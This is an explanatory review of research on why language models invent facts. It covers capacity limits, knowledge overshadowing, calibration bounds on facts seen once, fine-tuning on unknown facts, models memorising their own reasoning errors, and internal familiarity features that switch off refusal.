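Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report what looks like an extreme case of this. They trained four small transformers on two tasks, separately and together. One task was adding and subtracting single digits, with 196 expressions in the training data and four held out: 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. The other was reciting 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". They tested each held-out expression ten times.

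| Parameters (approx.) | Held-out arithmetic, trained alone | Capitals, trained alone | Held-out arithmetic, trained on both | Capitals, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500–2,100 | 40/40 | 8.2% | 0/40 | 2.0% |
| 5,300–6,600 | 0/40 | 100% | 0/40 | 87.6% |
| 20,000–23,000 | 0/40 | 100% | 0/40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0/40 | 100% | 0/40 | 100% |

The smallest model solved arithmetic it had never seen but could not learn the capitals. The larger models learned the capitals but failed on the new arithmetic. Barron and White conclude that limited capacity forces a model to find the underlying rule, while a larger model can memorise instead.

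Four expressions are weak evidence for this conclusion. The table also gives each model's best result during training, on an evaluation that included the held-out expressions. The smallest model had not learned general arithmetic either. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions and under 5% of the subtractions right. The researchers describe its success as narrow extrapolation.

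The result for joint training is weaker than it seems, because three of the four models had already failed the held-out arithmetic when they trained on arithmetic alone. Adding the capitals changed the outcome only for the smallest model, which then got only 31% of all additions and 39% of all subtractions right. This suggests that it was overloaded. The two datasets together contain fewer than 3,000 characters, so the largest model cannot have run out of room, and something else must explain why it did not learn the rule.

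The speed of learning, as well as room, could affect whether a model memorises or learns a rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible problems (6,328 examples for the prime 113). Some models learned the rule immediately even though their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to store the training answers. If only room mattered, models of that size would have started by memorising. Still larger models did memorise first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking.

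Song and Ye explain this as a race. To time memorisation on its own, they trained the same kinds of model on random answers. The number of passes through the data depended on the share $f$ of a model's capacity that the answers would fill:

$$\text{passes} \approx 12.1 \times e^{11.1 f}$$

A model needs about 3,100 passes through the training data to memorise the answers if they would fill half its capacity, but about 37 if they would fill a tenth. Larger models also learn the rule faster, but the speed-up is smaller, so above a certain size memorising is faster than learning the rule. That size correlates with the size at which grokking consistently begins, although the predicted size differs systematically from the observed one.

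Memorising first did not stop these larger models from learning the rule later. Barron and White's largest model, by contrast, still failed after 1.5 million training steps, possibly because it had only 196 examples to learn from. Still, the claim that big models memorise instead of generalising doesn't hold even for small transformers doing arithmetic.

### How training divides the room

Guo and Li argue that training fills a model's capacity with structure first, because grammar and common patterns help to predict text nearly everywhere, while a rare fact helps with only a few tokens. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, provide the best experimental evidence on how this works. They mixed invented biographies into web text and used it to train models of the openly available Pythia design, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.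 Each biography gave a person's randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer.

The models learned very few biographies until biographies made up a large enough share of the training text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when their share was between 10% and 25%, but its accuracy climbed steadily above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero accuracy up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

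That model did have room for the biographies, because it learned most of them when their share was higher. Gu and colleagues compare the choice to packing a knapsack, where each item has to justify the space it takes. Storing one bit about a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so the return depends on the fact's frequency. The return on using that bit for web text depends on how much the model has already learned about web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $A \cdot M^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, then one more unit of capacity lowers it by $\alpha A \cdot M^{-\alpha-1}$. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold:

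$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

As a model grows, each extra bit it stores about web text helps it less, so rarer facts become worth storing. A test with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency gave an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The pattern also appeared in three families of published models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2) on questions about facts from Wikidata, an online database. The larger the model, the less popular a fact could be before accuracy dropped below 60%. Popularity here means views of the Wikipedia article, a rough stand-in for how often the fact appears in training text.

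Models may still write about facts that fall below the threshold. Guo and Li describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which models wrote grammatical profiles of people who rarely appeared in the training data, but got the details wrong. The form of a profile was common enough for the models to learn, but the details about these people were not.

The theory implies that deleting some of the facts can increase the number a model learns, because the remaining ones then appear more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this. With all 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none. With a random half of them, it learned 37% of the original total, but with 62.5% of them, it again learned almost none.

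Models can fail to learn rules as well as facts. When the researchers added worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, models again failed completely until the examples were common enough or the model was large enough. Training therefore favours whatever reduces the loss most for the space it takes, whether that is a fact or a rule. A general rule often does this because it applies to many cases.

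### Models that memorised random answers

The main evidence against competition comes from Lamini, a company. In *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral v2, on questions whose answers they had replaced with 32 random characters. After 100 passes through the data, the models had memorised the answers almost perfectly, yet they still answered unrelated questions much as before. If facts and general ability competed for room, memorising the random answers should have made the models worse at those questions.

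Memorising random strings apparently neither harmed nor improved Llama 3's other answers. For example, it still said that cats should drink water and that the victims of the Salem witch trials were hanged. It also invented a study finding that men have more ribs than women, on a question that the original model had got wrong as well. Li and colleagues conclude that models have plenty of capacity for facts and hallucinate because ordinary training passes over each fact too few times. They estimate that reliable memorising takes about a hundred times as many steps as usual. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the paper also proposes the company's design, which stores facts in separate memory modules.

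The experiment shows that a model can memorise a modest number of facts without losing its general ability, but it is a weak test of whether room is scarce. A random character carries about 5 bits, so even a thousand such answers would take up only about 160,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits. The researchers also froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, which protected what the model had already learned.

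Lamini's results are also compatible with those of Gu and colleagues, even though Lamini's models memorised random strings in 100 passes while Gu and colleagues' models failed to memorise biographies in 3,000. Lamini's models trained only on the questions and answers, so no web text competed with them. In Gu and colleagues' terms, facts made up 100% of the data.

### Does capacity bind in large models?

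None of these experiments measured capacity in a frontier model of 2026. The largest models the researchers trained on a controlled mixture of facts and other text had 6.9 billion parameters, and there are only rough calculations for bigger models.

Capacity clearly limits how much training text a model can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about 0.002 bits of room for each token, so it can store only a tiny fraction of that text. But atomic facts take up much less room than the text that contains them. By Guo and Li's formula, a model needs about 20 bits per fact to accept every true claim and only one in a million false ones. If the same model used all its capacity for facts, it could hold about 1.4 billion of them to that standard. This is a generous upper limit, since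 language and rules need room too, but it suggests that a shortage of total space is not the main reason such models get ordinary facts wrong.

Capacity can still limit which facts a model stores. In the knapsack account, a model of any size does best by leaving out facts below some frequency and using the room to predict other text slightly better. This threshold is lower for larger models but never disappears. If the measured rate held, going from 8 billion to a trillion parameters would lower it about 260-fold. But the theory assumes a model that makes the best possible use of its capacity. Xu and colleagues state that their bounds do not determine how training allocates capacity, or whether any real model can reach those bounds.

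Keeping a model's size fixed while making facts more frequent in its training data can separate the two explanations. Gu and colleagues did this by continuing to train a 410-million-parameter model on data that included real Wikipedia biographies. They added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the total share of biographical text at 10%. When the short entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned twenty times as many. They stopped training when the loss on general text rose by 0.05, which corresponds to a drop of about 2% on other tests. The model could therefore hold many more facts than it learned in ordinary training, with little loss in its other abilities.

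## Do models invent facts by extending common patterns to rare cases?

A model can get a rare fact wrong because a more common one takes its place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. The model answers a question with several conditions as if one were missing, and combines parts of true facts into a false one. For example, when the researchers asked OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li, but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

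The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. When they asked OLMo for male nurses, its list included a woman, and female nurses appeared in the data about 22 times as often as male ones. When they asked who was *not* a physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Einstein. These prompts illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is. The count of zero is also odd evidence for overshadowing, because if female AI scientists never appeared in the data, there was no rarer fact to overshadow. The count probably missed some relevant text, since OLMo did name Fei-Fei Li.

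### Errors rise with the imbalance

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on invented facts to control how often each fact appeared. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, gives an example of the data. Five events have the location "Dubai" and a sixth has "Istanbul". Nothing in the description of the sixth event points to Istanbul, so the model has to memorise the answer. If it outputs "Dubai" for the sixth event, it has extended the common answer to the rare case.

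Both papers measure this with a relative hallucination rate:

$$R = \frac{\Pr(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare question})}{\Pr(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common question})}$$

If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the events whose correct answer is Dubai and for 45% of those whose correct answer is Istanbul, $R$ is 45/90, or 50%. Dividing by recall of the common fact matters because a model cannot extend an answer it has not learned.

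The table gives this rate, as a percentage, for two of the four tasks in the 2024 paper. The ratios are of common statements to rare ones.

| Model | Event times, 10:1 | Event times, 100:1 | Event locations, 10:1 | Event locations, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 59.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 76.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23.1 | 50.1 | 32.6 | 67.9 |
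| Pythia-410M | 16.5 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 60.0 |

The rate rose with the imbalance in every model and on every task. Questions containing "not" were especially hard. On those, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 72.7% at an imbalance of 10:1 to 83.0% at 100:1.

In the 2025 data, each group contains one rare statement whatever the ratio, so the rare fact appears as often at 100:1 as at 10:1 and only the number of competing statements increases. This is much better evidence that a common pattern causes the errors than OLMo's answers are, although each task had only ten such groups per ratio.

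It is less clear that the common fact suppresses a rare fact the model has stored, because the fine-tuning experiments did not check separately whether the models had stored the rare facts. If a model has failed to memorise where the sixth event took place, "Dubai" is its best guess, and the guess gets better as the imbalance grows. A model that ignored the event descriptions would score 100% on this measure.

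### A law for overshadowing

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that no earlier knowledge could interfere. The sequences had the same structure as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", with some shared text, a distinguishing part and an answer. The researchers varied one of three quantities at a time:

- **Popularity** ($P$) is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. With 100 common statements and one rare one, $P = 100$.
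- **Length** ($L$) compares the whole prompt with the part that distinguishes the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and there are six other words, so $L = (6+1)/1 = 7$. The wrong answer in this example is Kim Jong Un.
- **Size** ($S$) is the number of parameters, for example 2.8 billion for the largest Pythia model they used.

The relative hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

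$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Under this law, every doubling of the ratio adds the same number of percentage points. If going from 5:1 to 10:1 adds 6 points, so does going from 50:1 to 100:1.

The researchers then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, or about 4 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. That is a good result for such different data, but the law can only be approximate because the line would eventually pass 100%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had already reached 100% on random tokens in the 2024 experiments. In the 2024 fine-tuning on event times, Llama-2-7B's rate rose by 8.4 points from 25:1 to 50:1 and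 by 11.7 points from 50:1 to 100:1, although the law predicts equal increases for each doubling of the ratio.

For large commercial models, the 2025 paper gives only one example per model. GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had a 0% chance of being alive, but it said 50% when the word "dead" appeared inside a longer description of the box. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, wrongly credited a paper on scaling laws to Kaplan, who wrote a more famous paper on the subject. Both errors fit the law, but one prompt per model is not enough to test it.

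### Is this over-generalisation?

Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing happens because the model generalises the common pattern too far. Part of their evidence comes from gradients, the directions in which individual training examples push the weights. When many gradients agree, training strengthens whatever those examples have in common, and earlier work had linked such agreement to better generalisation. In the 2024 experiments, gradient agreement and hallucination both rose as the researchers increased the imbalance and the length of the shared text.

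However, the imbalance could explain both trends. If 100 of 101 examples have the same answer, their gradients will tend to agree, whether or not this agreement causes the error on the remaining example.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step and usually helps a model to generalise. More weight decay led to more hallucination. But weight decay also makes single exceptions harder to store, so the models may have memorised less as well as generalised more. These two effects are hard to separate when the rare fact is arbitrary, because the model can only avoid applying the common pattern to it by memorising the exception.

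The theoretical argument is a generalisation bound, which limits how much error a model can make on new examples of the common pattern. In outline,

$$\text{error} \lesssim \text{training error} + 2\mu\,\mathfrak{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of common statements, $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how easily this type of model can fit random noise, and $\mu$ shrinks as the shared text gets longer. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the last term falls from 0.39 with 10 common statements to 0.12 with 100.

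Adding common statements or lengthening the text they share therefore lowers the limit on error for the common pattern and raises the hallucination rate. But that limit does not cover the rare facts. A model could generalise the common pattern perfectly and still memorise every exception, so the match between the two trends is suggestive but does not prove causation.

### Overshadowing can be a stage in training

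In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured overshadowing throughout training instead of only at the end. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on groups of random tokens like those Zhang and colleagues used. The relative hallucination rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training, then fell to 0%.

They attribute this to how much each kind of fact contributes to the loss. With five common statements for every rare one, the rare ones account for only about a sixth of the loss at first, so training mostly improves the model's answers about the common ones. Once the model has learned those, almost all the remaining loss comes from the rare facts, and further training mostly corrects its answers about them.

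Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in finished language models because the training data is so large and varied that the models never train enough on many rare facts. In their experiments, recovery from overshadowing did take longer with more data. But Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies showed that more repetition may not always be enough.

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had stored a rare fact even though it gave the common answer. They took a fine-tuned model with 410 million parameters and removed internal connections that did little to distinguish the rare prompt from the common one. The reduced network correctly answered some prompts that the full model had got wrong. It had no further training, so the information must already have been in the weights. This is the most direct evidence for suppression. Methods that amplify the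 rarer answer as the model generates text also recover some lost facts. But Huang and colleagues chose how many connections to remove by searching for the version that most favoured the rare answer, and they did not report a success rate over many prompts.

### Confident guesses about unknown people

A model can also use a common pattern to answer a question about a fact it has never seen. In real data, for example, a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tests this behaviour with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's attribute takes the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise it takes a random value, so a higher $\rho$ makes the surname a stronger predictor.

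Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. If $\rho$ is 0, the best guess about an unfamiliar person's birthplace has a 0.5% chance of being right, while a model that has memorised a person's birthplace can be almost certain. Low confidence is then a good sign that the model is guessing. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the surname makes the best guess about 90% likely to be right. The model can then be confident about an unfamiliar person without misjudging the odds, which makes its guess hard to distinguish from a memorised fact.

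In the experiments, the researchers asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of 2,000 made-up people who had the same names but different middle names. They then tried to identify the invented answers from the model's uncertainty, its attention patterns, or probes of its internal activations. Some methods worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. The results were similar when they continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the same kind of data.

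Refusal training did not solve the problem. The researchers added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. As $\rho$ increased, the models refused fewer questions about other people they had never seen. Their accuracy on people they *had* seen also fell, almost entirely because they wrongly said "I don't know". Both errors suggest that the models had not learned to tell known people from unknown ones. The decline occurred in models with 1 billion parameters as well as those with 100 million. Models trained to refuse questions about one attribute also did not learn to refuse questions about the others.

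### Why a model that generalises will make such guesses

The paper also proves a version of this result for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to training examples. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. In one part of the data, 99% of the examples share a label, as with a surname that strongly predicts a birthplace. In another part, the labels are random, so the model can only memorise them. The sign of the model's output gives its prediction, and the distance from zero gives its confidence.

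The theorem concerns models that fit every training example, including the noisy ones, and still generalise well. As the training set grows, the output on an unseen example approaches 0 where the labels are random and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in absolute value where the labels are correlated. A rule that flags answers with confidence below 0.5, or even 0.9, would therefore catch guesses in the random part but almost none in the correlated part.

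A model could avoid this by responding only to near-exact matches with its training examples. It would then have low confidence about everything new, which would make its guesses easy to detect, but it would hardly generalise. In this setting, a model that generalises well has to rely on the correlation.

The proof also applies to extremely wide neural networks that behave like kernel regression, but nobody has shown that finished language models behave this way. The proof also uses one number for both the prediction and the confidence, whereas a language model might have a separate internal signal for whether a name is familiar. The probes in the surname experiments could have detected such a signal, and they also got worse as $\rho$ rose, but a simple probe can miss a signal.

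### Correlations in real questions

To test finished models, the same researchers used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not measure the correlations in the models' training data, so they used Wikipedia as a substitute. They compared the articles that mention the things named in a question with the articles that mention the things named in the model's answer:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of articles that mention both}}{\text{number of articles that mention either}}$$

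When this overlap was higher, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their answers as more certain and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most methods of detecting wrong answers did barely better than chance on the questions with the most overlap.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times the overlap with the right one (0.0099).

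The researchers think a general association overrode a specific fact here, since the correct fact was probably in the training data. But they did not test whether the model could recall it in another way. Adve's name also overlapped more with the wrong society (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002), so the error did not come only from her profession. More generally, these results are correlations, and the questions with high overlap may differ from the others in ways that also affect how easy the errors are to detect.

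### Do larger models invent more facts or fewer?

Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, while Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer facts. Both findings can be true, but there is only weak evidence that size itself makes overshadowing worse.

In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, the average rate within the Pythia family rose only from 77.3% with 160 million parameters to 78.4% with 1.4 billion, then reached 82.1% with 2.8 billion. Rates of 89–91% came from models with 6–7 billion parameters in other families, which differ from Pythia in more than size. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, training also differed between larger and smaller models. Those with 6–7 billion parameters were updated after every example and smaller ones after every 16, so the larger models got 16 times as many updates over the same number of passes through the data.

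The results also depend on when in training the models are tested. Huang and colleagues found that larger models showed overshadowing earlier but also recovered faster, so a larger model could look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later.

The relative hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, because the only wrong answers it counts are those that give the common answer to a rare question. For example, a small model might answer 10% of rare questions correctly, give the common answer to 20% and say something else on 70%, while a larger model answers 50% correctly and gives the common answer to 45%. If the two recall common facts equally well, the larger model's relative hallucination rate is more than twice as high, although it answers five times as many rare questions correctly.

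*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) covers much larger models, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, as one would expect if each separate fact takes up some of a model's capacity. Li scored only whether answers were right, so the result does not show how many wrong answers followed a common pattern.

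Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) test overshadowing more closely in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They collected 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others give 27 August. The models had to answer from stored knowledge. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave all the accounts, the percentage that gave only some, and the percentage that failed, either because they gave none of the accounts or because they included an error. The last column shows incomplete answers as a percentage of those with at least one account and no errors.

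| Model | All accounts | Some accounts | Failed | Incomplete, if any recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.0 | 55.9 | 23.0 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 | 54 |
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 | 46 |

Larger Qwen models were better at recalling the less common account, even though they also gave more incomplete answers. Incomplete answers rose from 17% of the total for the smallest model to 59% for the largest. This rise alone doesn't show that overshadowing grew, because the smallest model usually failed to recall anything correct. Among answers with something correct and nothing wrong, the incomplete share fell from 91% to 65%.

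Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public web collection supported each account. Models gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the less common account. When more documents supported the dominant account, models failed less often but gave incomplete answers more often. This matches what overshadowing predicts, although the web collection is only a stand-in for the models' training data. Leaving out an account is also a milder error than inventing a fact, since the date the model gives may be correct.

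Models may get many rare facts wrong because they do not know them, rather than because of suppression. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on about 791,000 rare facts in Arabic and English. In each language, each model failed to show knowledge of 67–93% of the facts, and longer reasoning rarely helped. A common pattern may still determine which wrong answer a model gives. But the capacity limits that Xu and colleagues derived would lead to false claims even if every fact were equally common.

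## What other causes of invented facts have been found?

When a fact is missing from a model's training data, no balance between memorising and generalising can supply it, but the model may answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers have proposed several causes for such answers. Some are alternatives to the hypothesis that models lean too far towards memorising or generalising, and others fill gaps in it.

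### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor of text has to invent some facts, even if its training data contains no errors and its memory has no limit. Their argument applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because miscalibration raises the loss.

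Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about a person whose birthday is stated only once. If you remove one of the 100 million at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data doesn't give that person's birthday. Almost the same reasoning applies to the next birthday statement somebody writes, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns a person whose birthday the model has never seen. This way of estimating what a sample lacks goes back to Alan Turing.

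A calibrated model states birthdays that are missing from its training data about as often as people do. It has to guess these dates, so 364 out of 365 of them are wrong, and close to 20% of all the birthdays it states are false. It could avoid this by only repeating statements from training, but then it would give no probability to a fifth of the statements that people go on to write. The number of people mentioned only once in training indicates how many others are missing, though the model may still get the birthdays right for the people mentioned once.

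Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. With 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the miscalibration. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the floor for the birthdays is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The original bound is too loose for this example because, at the same level of confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true claims to false ones. That term is 300/364, which alone is more than 0.20.

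The newer bound follows from a more general result, that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them:

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$|V|$ and $|E|$ are now the numbers of valid and false statements. The misjudgement rate is the share of test statements the model gets wrong when it accepts those with a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects the rest. For a person it has never seen, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true one. If half the test statements are true, it misjudges half of them. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the chance of guessing a birthday wrong.

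Guo and Li's model invents facts for lack of memory, whereas Kalai and Vempala's does so for lack of data.

For facts missing from the data, this argument offers an alternative explanation to the hypothesis about balance. A model could memorise everything it has seen and correctly generalise that birthdays fall throughout the year, and it would still invent dates. But the argument doesn't cover facts that appear repeatedly, or sums, which follow rules. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications appear in several places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although models are notorious for it. Those errors must have another cause, such as limited capacity or knowledge overshadowing.

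The original bound also assumes that the training data makes no unseen claim look more likely than another. According to *Innovation* (2026), dropping part of this assumption makes the error term grow with the size of the training data until the bound becomes useless.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once went from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Small transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies showed a similar trend.

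The theory also implies that a model can invent fewer facts if it becomes miscalibrated. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, T5-Small produced about 40% fewer false statements. But in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chat models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miscalibration can therefore reduce or increase false statements, depending on which statements gain probability.

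### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Later training can make a model get facts wrong that it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked it each question with ten prompts, and for each prompt recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as "unknown" if none of these answers was right, and as "highly known" if the most likely answer was right for all ten prompts.

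They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it learned the unknown ones much more slowly. If training stopped after 5–10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had memorised them all and become worse at answering other questions.

The damage was greatest when all the fine-tuning facts were unknown. Accuracy on separate, highly known facts was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after 50 passes. A model that trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so long training was not enough to cause the drop. Across all the mixtures and training lengths, overall accuracy in per cent roughly followed a straight line:

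$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the fine-tuning data made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Learning unknown facts therefore cost about as much accuracy as learning known ones gained. The harm also reached kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, though the coefficient for unknown facts was then only −3.0.

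Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. If so, memorising and over-generalising both contribute, since the model memorises particular answers and then extends the habit of answering to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

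Ordinary forgetting may also explain invented facts, because memorising thousands of new facts may overwrite old ones. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer no longer fell with longer training. This fits both explanations, because the change removed both the new facts and the habit of unsupported answering.

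Lamini's experiment, in which memorising random strings did little damage, doesn't settle the question. Its frozen weights would limit forgetting, and producing random characters is a less natural habit to extend to ordinary questions than producing plausible names or places. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, so it is unclear how much the effect varies between models.

### Memorising its own mistakes

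A model can also memorise and repeat a falsehood, such as a misconception that was common in its training text. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models also memorise falsehoods they generate themselves.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer, but training makes the whole chain more probable. In Atmakuru and Goyal's example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after suggesting, then retracting, that the mountain is in Arizona. Training reinforces the false suggestion along with the rest. Trying an idea and dropping it can help a model solve a mathematics problem, but when a question only needs recall, it mostly adds false statements to the text that training rewards.

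Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in the reasoning behind correct answers, and made each one an option in a four-option multiple-choice question. They measured how much more often the model chose the false statement after the training step that had rewarded it. The average increase was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training set, which received no reward.

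Retracting a false statement made almost no difference, as the increases for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in every model. The models also became worse at rejecting the false statements after the reward, choosing "none of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was an option.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions, probably because of how the training method, GRPO, sizes rewards. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same question, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. In a group of eight attempts, it reinforces a correct one seven times as strongly if it is the only correct one as it would if seven were correct. It reinforces the false statements in that attempt's reasoning just as strongly.

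The increase of about five points is modest, and choosing a false option in a test is different from stating it unprompted in conversation. However, the false statements also became more probable as free text, and a second pass through the training data did not generally make the models forget them. The models had many false statements to memorise, since between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained one.

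This cause competes with the idea that models invent facts by extending a pattern too far. The model may have first made up the statement by generalising, but by the end of training it is partly recalling that statement. More memorisation would make such errors worse.

### Mistaking a familiar name for a known fact

A model needs some internal signal of whether it can recall the answer in order to abstain at the right times. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a network's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Some features responded to "known" names, meaning people, films or places the model could recall facts about, and others responded to "unknown" names, for which it could not. Strengthening an "unknown"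 feature made the chat version of the model refuse questions about known names, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about unknown ones.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays. When the researchers activated the familiarity features, it said he plays chess.

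The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that the name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model lacked the information to answer.

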